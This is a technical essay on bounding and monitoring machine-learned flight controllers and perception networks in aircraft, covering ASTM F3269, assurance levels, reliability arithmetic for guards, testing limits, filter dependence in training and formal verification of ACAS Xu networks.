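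Existing development rules are stricter, according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), by Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues at the defence company BAE Systems, the University of York and a NASA research centre. They conclude that a level A guard is acceptable only if the learned function reaches at least level C, the guard correctly detects all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the function can make the guard fail. They think separating the guard from the function could meet the last condition, but doubt that a learned function can meet the other two.

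The draft table supports their level C minimum, but only for catastrophic failures. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) also report that the aircraft guidelines pair a level C function with a level A monitor. SAE's revision B, published in December 2023, kept the general principles and moved the details to a companion document, ARP4761A.

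ASTM F3269 and the development rules therefore conflict mainly over functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. If the worst outcome is major, the draft rules set no fixed minimum. A function whose failure would have no safety effect while the guard is working could then be at level E, which has no objectives. This may be the case for some small drones flying over empty land. For an air taxi's flight control, a designer who follows F3269 with a wholly unassured function would not meet ARP4754A and would have to persuade the authority to accept the bound as an alternative.

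One design can also satisfy both documents. In F3269, a part is assured if it has enough evidence to show an acceptable level of rigour. A function developed to level C for a level A job does not have enough, so it still counts as unassured, and the designer can bound it.

The reason for keeping a minimum is to avoid relying on one safeguard. The FAA's older circular *AC 25.1309-1A* lists fail-safe design techniques, such as backups and isolation, and warns that one alone is seldom adequate. A guard already combines several of these, so the circular does not settle the dispute. But if the guard has an undiscovered flaw, the quality of the function inside it is the only protection left.

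A designer may also earn credit for evidence that falls short of a full level. In a 2016 paper on autopilots for light aircraft, Hook and colleagues argued that engineers need not treat the complex function entirely as a black box. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a key insight and say it allows partial credit for any development assurance already performed. A component from the car industry might come with test records and years of service data. How much credit an authority should give for such records is a matter of judgement, because the level table has no intermediate levels.

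Connections between the function and the guard can also cancel the saving. If the monitor relies on data that the complex function's software has cleaned up, that software must meet the guard's assurance level. Fenn and colleagues identify a subtler case, in which tests show that a network performs badly in certain conditions and the designer sets the monitor to switch to the backup in those conditions. The aircraft's safety then depends on the tests having identified the conditions correctly, but the network's developers may have run them with only level C rigour.

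### Credit counts only once

Suppose a large delivery drone could kill several people if it fell on a crowd. Its parachute system works independently of its flight control, so the designer assigns level A to the parachute system and level C to the flight control. The designer then puts a neural network behind a monitor inside the flight control. If the designer treated the flight control as an ordinary level C function, the third row of the table would apply, so the monitor would need level C and the network would have no fixed minimum.

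The draft rules forbid this second reduction. If a function starts in the catastrophic row, the designer must stay in that row however many times they divide the function, so the network still needs at least level C. Fenn and colleagues likewise write that a designer can take assurance credit only once. Without the rule, a designer could split a level A function into two parts at level B, split each of those into two at level C, and end up with four level C parts doing a level A job. Beland reports that certification specialists had raised this concern about an earlier draft.

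The rule matters for F3269 because designers can put one bound around part of the function and another around the whole. The second bound may make the aircraft safer, but it earns no further reduction in level.

### What the failure rates add up to

Suppose the complex function heads for a limit once in 100 flight hours, and the guard fails to stop it once in 1,000 such demands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the rate at which the aircraft crosses the limit is

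1/100 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that 1% of the misbehaviours have a cause that also disables the guard. A loss of satellite positioning, for example, could both mislead the network and blind the monitor. This cause alone gives

1/100 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁴ per hour

and the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 9,100 hours. For a fleet of 100 drones that each fly 500 hours a year, that changes one escape every two years into five or six a year.

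Whether either figure is good enough depends on the aircraft and the harm a failure could cause. The FAA's guidance for small airplanes relaxes the limit for catastrophic failures to about 10⁻⁶ for the lightest single-engine class. European guidance on containing drones has used 10⁻⁴ for flights next to crowded areas.

| Limit per flight hour | Independent failures (10⁻⁵) | With 1% shared causes (1.1 × 10⁻⁴) |
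|---|---|---|
| Large airplane, catastrophic: 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 times too high | 110,000 times too high |
| Lightest airplanes, catastrophic: 10⁻⁶ | 10 times too high | 110 times too high |
| Large airplane, major: 10⁻⁵ | At the limit | 11 times too high |
| Drone leaving its volume near crowds: 10⁻⁴ | Meets it | Just misses it |

The strictest limit comes from the size of a fleet. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of these 100 failures should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. To meet that rate for a function that misbehaves once every 100 hours, the guard could let through only one misbehaviour in 10 million, whatever the cause.

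A better guard barely helps once shared causes dominate. If the guard failed once in 10,000 demands instead of once in 1,000, the total would fall by only 8%. Halving the shared causes would cut it by about 45%, and making the complex function misbehave a tenth as often would cut it by 90%. The effect of the function's misbehaviour rate is the strongest argument for asking for evidence about the function. If that rate is unknown, nobody can calculate the total, however good the guard is.

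A shared cause of failure can lie in a component that seems to be part of the protection. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from angle-of-attack data. Littlewood and Rushby use the accident to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has diverse backups. The input manager in F3269 can be one too, because both the monitor and the recovery functions depend on its output.

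### A guard that may be perfect

Multiplying the failure probabilities needs justification, because independent development does not make failures independent. Some situations are harder than others. If one program fails, the situation is probably hard, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail too. Rushby notes in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that the same applies to a system and its monitor.

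Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for pairs in which one part is very simple. The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels could shut down the reactor. The main channel had about 100,000 lines of software and was required to have a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 demands. The other channel was hard-wired and so simple that it might have contained no design faults.

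They call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect channel, that it fails every time the complex one does. Then

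probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because perfection is a fixed property of the design. A difficult situation makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it cannot add a fault to a channel that has none.

The number for the guard is now the probability that its design is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A guard that fails once in 1,000 demands will let some misbehaviours through in any large fleet, whereas one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect will most likely let none through. But if the flaw exists, every drone of that type has it, and the calculation assumes the guard never works. The result therefore expresses confidence in a design rather than a frequency an operator could expect to observe.

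Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their estimates may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then doubt the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an extra term, C, for the probability of a fault common to both channels. If P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates, the bound becomes

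C + P_A × P_B

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. British assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ because they always have some doubt about the top-level requirements.

An aircraft function runs continuously instead of waiting for demands, so for monitored systems the formula uses a rate:

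M₁ + F_A × P_B1

F_A is the complex function's failure rate per hour, P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M₁ is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the function and the monitor share. With F_A at 10⁻², P_B1 at 10⁻³ and M₁ at 10⁻⁴, the formula gives the same 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ as before. Littlewood and Rushby believe that good design can make M₁ very small, and they consider a P_B1 of 10⁻³ a modest claim for a simple, formally verified monitor.

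Three assumptions need care when the complex function is learned. First, Littlewood and Rushby assume that the function is highly reliable and that evidence such as realistic testing supports its failure rate. A wholly unassured function has no such evidence, so its failure rate, F_A, is a guess.

Second, the argument covers the monitor, which raises an alarm, but not the recovery, which is left to a larger system. A recovery function with perfect software can still fail in a strong gust, so its success varies from one occasion to the next. The drone with a 15-metre margin at its geofence crossed the fence in one recovery out of 740. If a misbehaviour occurs every 100 hours, these failed recoveries alone give 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ crossings per hour, more than the contribution from a possibly imperfect monitor.

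Third, the monitor must check the right property. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a near-perfect monitor is of little use if the property it checks is a poor sign of the danger. Distance from a geofence is a good sign of an imminent crossing, but it is much harder to find a good sign that a learned vision system has missed an obstacle.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but so rarely that the difference from a perfect channel hardly matters. This makes the claim about the guard easier to defend. Assessors must still account for how their beliefs about the two channels depend on each other.

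### When the guard acts without need

A guard also adds a danger of its own, because it may intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include this by weighting each kind of failure by its cost:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

The first half is the cost of a missed failure, c₁, times its rate. In the second half, c₂ is the cost of a needless activation, M₂ is the rate of such activations from shared mechanisms, P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes them, and F_B2 is how often they happen if the flaw is present. F_A does not appear in the second half. A better complex function reduces missed failures but not needless activations, since the monitor can activate needlessly in any hour of flight.

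Suppose a drone's parachute opens needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and each needless descent does, on average, a tenth as much harm as a missed failure. The needless openings then add as much risk as the shared causes in the earlier example. The designer can keep this risk small by making the recovery gentler or by testing the monitor on long periods of normal flight. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P_B2 might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ without such testing, but that failure-free tests supporting an F_B2 of about 10⁻³ could relax the requirement on P_B2 to a similar value.

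A monitor can cause harm while meeting its specification exactly. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays for a while when the pilots badly needed them.

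Attempts to prevent needless alarms can also create a shared cause of failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled the transfer pumps could not send its commands. A separate unit detected the low fuel, but the warning computer ignored that unit unless both control computers had failed, and it wrongly registered one as working. Littlewood and Rushby, who suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false warnings, would have preferred a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor could have given an early warning with few false alarms.

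For a drone, the equivalent mistake would be to let the monitor act only when the neural network also reports low confidence. This would reduce false alarms, but it would prevent the monitor from acting when the network is wrong and reports high confidence.

### What testing can establish

Testing the complete system counts failures from any cause, so it seems to avoid these assumptions, but it takes far too long for the strictest limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

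Fixing errors as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of its inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after several repairs. They calculated that if this trend continued to the required reliability, engineers would have to remove 23 errors, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Testing also cannot show that two parts fail independently. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, engineers could test the pair for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure, so they might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Experiments with less reliable programs give good reason to doubt independence. Knight and Leveson had 27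 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

Flight testing can, however, check whether small drones meet their limits. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 flight hours without a failure, which 50 drones could complete by flying 600 hours each. The shared causes in the earlier example would produce about three failures in that time, so such a test could reveal them.

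Engineers can also test a guard separately and much faster, because they can create the emergencies. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 successful recoveries. At 20 seconds each, a simulator could run them in 17 hours. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish very high reliability if the system rarely acts and engineers can test it quickly. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argues that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

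These tests are valid only if the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in operation, and even then Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of such testing at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. For a guard, those probabilities depend on how the complex function misbehaves. Passing 3,000 tests with gentle drifts towards a fence does not show that a guard can stop a sudden dive, and a new version of the complex function may replace one kind of error with the other.

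### Updating the complex function after approval

One of F3269's main attractions is that developers can keep improving the complex function after the aircraft enters service. This is especially useful for a neural network, which they may retrain whenever they have new data. ASTM says upgrades should minimise later changes to the approval, but it doesn't promise that none will be necessary.

The promise is strongest if the approval did not depend on any assumptions about the complex function. If the monitor tracks only the aircraft's motion, and the designer has shown that recovery works from every state the aircraft can physically reach at the threshold, it does not matter which program flew it there. Many approvals will depend on assumptions about the complex function, and an update can then change what the guard must handle even if the guard's code stays the same.

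| Change in the new version | Effect on the guard | What the designer has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves more often | More demands | Overall failure rate |
| Flies faster or manoeuvres harder | Less time and room to recover | Trigger threshold |
| Flies in stronger wind or at new heights | Unfamiliar conditions | Coverage |
| Needs more computing or power | Slower response if they share hardware | Timing |
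| Begins to use the monitor's sensor | More shared causes | Independence |
| Flies closer to the limits | More needless activations | False alarm rate |

For example, if a retrained network flies the geofenced drone at 25 metres per second instead of 20, the stopping distance rises from 60 to 91 metres, and a fixed threshold of 60 metres is no longer safe. The designer could prevent this by making the guard also limit the drone to the speed used in the original calculation.

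After a network update, a monitor that checks the network's commands needs more attention than one that tracks the aircraft. The designer of the command monitor may have chosen its rules to catch the old version's mistakes, and the new version may make mistakes those rules miss.

Credit for evidence about the function also makes updates harder. If the authority accepted the function at level C, any changes to it must also meet level C. If the approval was based on at most one misbehaviour in 100 hours, the developer must show that the new version meets that figure too. A designer who claims less about the function can update it freely but must rely more on the guard. If the function misbehaved once an hour, the guard in the example would let the drone cross its limit once in 1,000 hours, even without shared causes of failure.

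Renewing a modest claim is practical. About 300 flight hours without a misbehaviour would show with 95% confidence that a new version misbehaves less than once in 100 hours. A claim of less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours for each new version, so a company that retrained its network every month would need more than four drones flying day and night to renew it. Engineers should count every time the function heads for a limit, including when the guard stops it, because a flight that ends safely may still contain a demand on the guard.

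## Can a learned flight controller be bounded?

Run-time assurance suits flight controllers better than any other learned component, because a controller can do harm only by moving the aircraft, and conventional sensors can measure that movement. If a neural network steers a drone towards a fence, the monitor needs only the drone's position, speed and braking ability to calculate whether it can still stop, regardless of the network's size.

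Physics also limits the damage one bad command can do. The 71-metre threshold in the geofence example is based on the drone accelerating towards the fence as hard as it can during the delay, so it covers every command the network could send, including ones nobody thought to test.

Monitoring is easier if the network sets something that changes slowly, such as the heading, and a conventional autopilot carries it out. A network that moves the control surfaces directly could roll a small aircraft upside down in about a second, so the monitor must check the aircraft's attitude and rotation as well as its position, and the recovery function must be able to right the aircraft.

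### Two learned controllers with a pilot in reserve

Nagarajan and colleagues describe two learned controllers from the appendices of F3269. The first, from Mike Vukas of the FAA, is a machine-learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the run-time assurance system hands control to a recovery function. As a second backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

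In the previous section's example with independent failures, the aircraft crossed a limit once in 100,000 hours. A pilot who rescued it nine times out of ten would reduce this to once in a million hours. To match that without a pilot, the designer would need a guard ten times better or another recovery function, such as a parachute. A parachute replaces only the pilot's recovery action, so the designer would also need an independent way to detect that the first guard has failed, which the pilot did by looking out of the window.

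Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy contributed the second example, an adaptive controller of a type that has flown on experimental aircraft for two decades. Engineers design the controller from a mathematical model of the aircraft, and a neural network learns in flight how the real aircraft differs from the model. For example, if the model predicts a roll rate of 30 degrees per second and the aircraft rolls at only 24, the network learns to command 25% more. A human safety pilot takes over if the aircraft behaves badly.

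In the simplest version of this design, the safety pilot is the only monitor and recovery function. Under ASTM's coverage formula, removing the pilot would leave no coverage, whereas the machine-learning autopilot would still have its automatic layer. To replace the pilot, the designer would have to add a monitor for attitude, rotation and position, and a backup controller that does not learn.

A fixed backup may be least able to fly the aircraft when the network is correcting the most. Engineers use adaptive control partly for damaged aircraft, and *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* notes that controllers designed entirely before flight have limited ability to recover from failures. The monitor could therefore track the size of the network's correction and end the flight while the backup can still control the aircraft.

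ASTM treats an adaptive controller flown within the pilot's sight and one flown beyond it as separate cases. Beyond sight, the pilot depends on a data link. If the link delay and the pilot's reaction time total two seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres before the pilot intervenes.

A controller that learns in flight can also work against its own safety filter. If the filter weakens a command, the aircraft responds less than the network predicted. The network may then adapt as if the aircraft had a fault and command even more next time. A designer can prevent this by basing the learning on the command the aircraft actually received. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a controller that avoided harmful interactions with its filter while keeping the aircraft within its flight limits.

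### Looking for hazards before the flight

A safe aircraft needs more than a working filter. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines hazards in a proposed flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and a filter using control barrier functions would keep it away from the lead and inside a geofence. The candidate test aircraft, the VISTA and a modified Learjet, each have a second monitor that hands control to a safety pilot if, for example, the load or the angle of the wings to the airflow exceeds its limits. The safety pilot could also take over at any time.

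The method, systems theoretic process analysis, looks for accidents caused by design errors and bad interactions between parts as well as by broken parts. The team first listed five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission, and then six hazards that could lead to them:

- The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground.
- It goes out of control.
- It leaves its permitted airspace.
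- It manoeuvres violently enough to hurt the pilot or damage the structure.
- It loses the test data.
- It does not carry out the planned operations.

Next, they drew a diagram of the signals between the network, filter, monitor, pilot and aircraft. For each signal, they considered whether it would be dangerous to send it in the wrong situation, omit it, send it too early or too late, continue it too long or stop it too soon. They then worked out how each dangerous case could arise and wrote requirements to prevent it.

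| What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The network sends the filter no command | The filter uses the last command or, if there is none, assumes the current manoeuvre continues |
| The filter receives a faulty position report | It checks inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot if they are unreasonable |
| The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a switch that expects knots | Both use the same units and format |
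| The filter's calculation takes too long | It finishes within a set part of each time slot |
| Someone turns the filter back on when the aircraft is already over the fence | The control panel checks for this and warns the crew first |

These faults have little to do with machine learning and would also threaten a bounded conventional autopilot. A unit mix-up, for instance, would turn 300 feet per second into 300 knots, which is 69% faster. The guarantee that a filter works for any controller does not cover such errors in the system around the filter.

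The analysis also shows how much the design depends on people on board. Seven of the 16 requirements for the filter's output involve alerting the crew or relying on the safety pilot. Others call for a "contingency plan" without specifying its content, and Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues acknowledge that writing these plans is a substantial task. On an aircraft with nobody on board, an alert is useful only if it triggers an automatic response or reaches a remote pilot in time.

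The safety pilot also enforces four soft constraints that the filter does not. The wingman should stay behind the lead's tail when close, fly no higher than the lead so that the pilot can see it, approach smoothly, and avoid the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it. The team wanted these constraints in the network's training, but they are not hard limits, because briefly crossing the jet wash may be harmless while staying in it could cause a loss of control.

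The filter has no information about jet wash, so it could steer the wingman away from a collision and into the turbulence. The designer could make avoiding jet wash a hard limit by using the paper's simplified definition, a zone extending 50 feet from the lead's path over the previous 60 seconds. The filter would then have to find manoeuvres that avoid both the lead and this zone, which is 12 kilometres long if the lead flies at 200 metres per second.

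Even the two automatic guards could conflict. If the filter's avoidance manoeuvre exceeds the outer monitor's limits, the monitor disconnects both the network and the filter and hands the aircraft to the pilot mid-manoeuvre. The team therefore required the filter to work within those limits, but did not specify how much margin it needs. They also left the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed interventions for later design work. The analysis covers a planned test, so it provides a useful list of things to check but no evidence that the requirements are sufficient.

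### Training with the filter switched on

One of the team's requirements is that training include penalties when the network approaches the limits, a safety filter, or both. Experiments by a group that included Hobbs suggest that these options have quite different effects.

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score. A filter can prevent crashes during training, which is valuable if real hardware is used, but the network may never learn to stay safe without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 networks, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training arrangement. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to obey a speed limit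 that fell as it approached its target.

They then ran each trained network 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. A large drop in performance without the filter meant the network had come to depend on it. The table gives success rates for a filter that simulates the recovery and switches to a backup controller. In some training runs, the network also lost points each time the filter intervened.

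| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence appeared in only some cases, and a penalty reduced it but did not always prevent it. Networks trained with identical settings but different random starting values could differ in whether they became dependent, so a company that retrains its network cannot assume that the new version will be as independent as the old one.

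Dependence on the filter was less common when it used a safe region calculated in advance. In two-dimensional docking, networks trained without a penalty succeeded in 85% of runs with this filter on and 83% with it off, even though it intervened in about 70% of time steps. For networks trained with a penalty, it intervened only about once in 660 steps, and success rates were slightly higher, at 88% with the filter on and 89% with it off. The number of interventions is therefore a better guide than the success rate to how much the guard will have to do in service.

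Results were particularly bad when the training program recorded the filter's replacement commands as if the network had chosen them. With one of the two learning algorithms, networks trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for only about 65 with it off.

The most consistently successful networks were trained without a filter and lost points for breaking the limits. This is probably the best approach in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty if training itself has to be safe. Their tasks were much simpler than flying an aircraft, and they left sensor noise for future work, so their percentages don't indicate how often a flight controller would come to depend on the filter.

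Dependence on the filter may matter less if the filter will always be on in flight. *Learning When to Act* (2026) takes a more favourable view of this dependence. Its network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and the filter provides a minimum level of safety that the network can use. Removing both the filter and its penalty reduced the average wait on a simulated quadrotor from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and tripled a measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the penalty.

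Relying on a filter in this way is reasonable only if the designer counts it as part of normal control. The safety calculations in the previous section treated the guard, which here is the filter, as a backup that rarely acts. If the network needs the filter every few seconds, a filter failure is enough to endanger the aircraft, even when the network is working exactly as trained. Designers should therefore test each version in a simulator with the filter off, even if they never intend to fly it that way.

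### Learned controllers in flight

Have Leash was meant to use a real aircraft to compare networks trained with and without a filter. Learned controllers have since flown on several aircraft, but there seems to be no public record of an automatic bound overriding a learned controller in flight.

The most recent flights, like the VISTA's intercepts, are military. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can take control with a switch. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes trials of combat beyond visual range in which agents trained in simulation flew a Gripen E fighter.

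*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes flights of a Cessna Citation II business jet whose controller learned in the air, a first for that class of aircraft. The controller repeatedly estimates how small control movements change the aircraft's motion and uses the estimate to choose commands that keep future errors small.

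Singletary and colleagues designed their Guardrails filter to supervise both people and AI controllers, so the obvious next experiment would be to repeat their VISTA tests, replacing the pilot with a network trained to try to violate the limits.

Researchers have also tried limiting the learned part's share of control from the start. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a network adds a bounded correction to a conventional controller's commands on a simulated F-18. The combination gave the best overall results in recovering from upsets. Because the maximum correction is known, engineers can treat the network much like a gust of known strength when they analyse the conventional controller. The design's safety filter limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move, but this alone would not keep the aircraft above a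 minimum height or inside a fence.

### Proving properties of the network itself

For some learned controllers, a bound is of little use. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers calculated a score for each of these five options in a huge number of possible encounters and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system chooses the option with the lowest score. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

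A monitor that could detect bad advice from these networks would itself have to be a collision-avoidance system. A designer would also want to use a function like ACAS Xu for recovery, and F3269 requires recovery functions to be assured. Engineers therefore need evidence about the networks themselves.

Mathematical proof is one source of evidence. For example, an imaginary network has one input, x, between 0 and 6, and two units. The first unit outputs x, and the second outputs x − 2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a bank angle in degrees, equal to five times the first unit's output minus three times the second's. An engineer wants to prove that the angle never exceeds 20 degrees.

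A quick estimate treats the units separately. The first is at most 6 and the second at least 0, so the output is at most 30 degrees, which proves nothing useful. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a better answer:

- If x is at most 2, the second unit is zero and the output is 5x, which is at most 10 degrees.
- If x is more than 2, the output is 5x − 3(x − 2) = 2x + 6, which is at most 18 degrees.

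The output therefore never exceeds 18 degrees for any input in the range. Testing could not establish this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs. The proof is difficult because each unit can be on or off, which creates a large number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that avoids most of these combinations by splitting cases only when it has to. For example, they used it to prove that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The proof succeeded for all 42 networks they tested for this property. Reluplex also found an input for which one network violated a different property, and it ran out of time on some other checks.

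Such a proof covers only the property engineers have written down. It shows that the network gives suitable advice for a given set of measurements, but not that the measurements are right or that a whole sequence of turns avoids a collision. Engineers also have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network. A proof made before flight would not hold for either of the learned controllers in ASTM's appendices, because their weights change during flight.

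### Keeping part of the table

The ACAS Xu networks are copies of a table that engineers can still consult, which is an unusual advantage. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses the networks together with part of the original table. Engineers divide the possible encounters into small regions and try to prove that a network's advice is acceptable throughout each one. Where the proof fails, the aircraft carries that part of the table and uses it instead of the network. If the proof failed in 5% of the regions, and each region took up an equal share of the table, the aircraft would carry about 100 megabytes of data instead of the full two gigabytes.

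Like run-time assurance, this design switches from a network to a more trustworthy alternative. But engineers decide before flight which encounter regions trigger the switch, so the aircraft does not need to be heading for danger first. The design requires a trusted answer for every input, and a network that learned to follow a power line by trial and error has no table of such answers to fall back on.

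| | Bounding | Proof | Network with table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers need | Limits on the aircraft's state and a working recovery | A precise property of the network's inputs and outputs | A trusted answer for every input |
| What they can show | The aircraft stays within its limits | The network has that property over a stated range | The advice is acceptable in every region |
| After retraining | Recheck any assumptions about the network | Repeat the proof | Repeat the proofs and update the stored table |
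| If the network learns in flight | Still works if it assumes nothing about the network | Proof no longer holds | Proofs no longer hold |

Engineers can combine these methods. For example, a proof that the power-line network never commands more than 20 degrees of bank would let the monitor's designer assume a less severe worst case and set the threshold closer to the limit.

### Safe flights that fail

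A bound cannot make a poor controller perform its task well. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with one of the two learning algorithms succeeded in no more than 6% of two-dimensional docking runs, even with the filter on. The filter enforced the speed limits, but most runs lasted nearly the full 1,000 steps without a docking, partly because the scoring system had been tuned for the other algorithm.

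A power-line drone could fail in the same way. If its network kept steering towards the line and the recovery function kept steering it back, the drone would keep to its five-metre limit but inspect nothing before the battery ran low. An operator would call that a failed flight, and it might become dangerous if the designer had not set a minimum battery charge.

The designer can add limits for hazards such as a low battery or jet wash, but only if the monitor has a trusted measurement of each one. Battery charge is fairly easy to measure. To stop the drone from hitting a crane beside the power line, the monitor needs the crane's position, which may have to come from a camera and another neural network if the crane is not on any map.

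## Can learned perception be monitored?

When a steering network makes a mistake, the aircraft moves the wrong way, and ordinary sensors can measure that. A perception network identifies what is around the aircraft, usually from camera images, and its mistakes may not show in the aircraft's motion. If it classifies a car park as clear for landing when a child is playing there, the drone's position, speed and bank angle look normal throughout the descent.

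The argument that a monitor cannot catch such mistakes has three steps:

1. To tell that a report is wrong, a monitor needs trusted information to compare it with.
2. Designers use learned perception because no trusted source on board has that information.
3. The monitor must therefore either solve the same perception problem itself or check something weaker than whether the report is true.

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes a dilemma in monitoring a perception network. A monitor that interprets the scene with conventional software will probably be less accurate than the network and raise false alarms. If it were just as accurate, the designer could use it instead of the network. If the monitor uses machine learning, it needs assurance too. Collins Aerospace shared this concern and asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups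 that are easier to verify than the learned component.

A monitor can reject an implausible report, such as a car 40 metres long, without independent information about what is there. To catch wrong reports that look plausible, which are the dangerous ones, it needs a trusted source to compare them with.

The claim that no trusted source exists is weaker. Often there is one, but it is less precise, works only some of the time or answers a narrower question. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which concerns self-driving cars, points out that a car can avoid a collision without knowing what kind of object is ahead. It needs only the distance to the object, within a known error, and a line on the road that it must not cross. A monitor that only has to stop the car therefore needs less information than a network that plans a route around cyclists. Some questions have no easier version, though,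 and a monitor can't tell whether someone is standing under a tree without observing the area beneath it.

### Solving the same problem twice

A monitor that repeats the perception task can still be useful if it has better information than the network. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tried this for a drone that fails over a city and must find somewhere to land. A network labels each pixel of a photograph taken from about 50 metres up with a category such as road, building or tree. The software then lists spots with no road, car or building within a safety radius of at least two metres, and ranks them. The monitor checks the spots in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

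They tested three monitors, the second and third as additions to the first:

- The full-resolution check runs the same network again on a small patch around the chosen spot. The first pass uses a shrunken image, because labelling the whole picture at full size takes about a minute.
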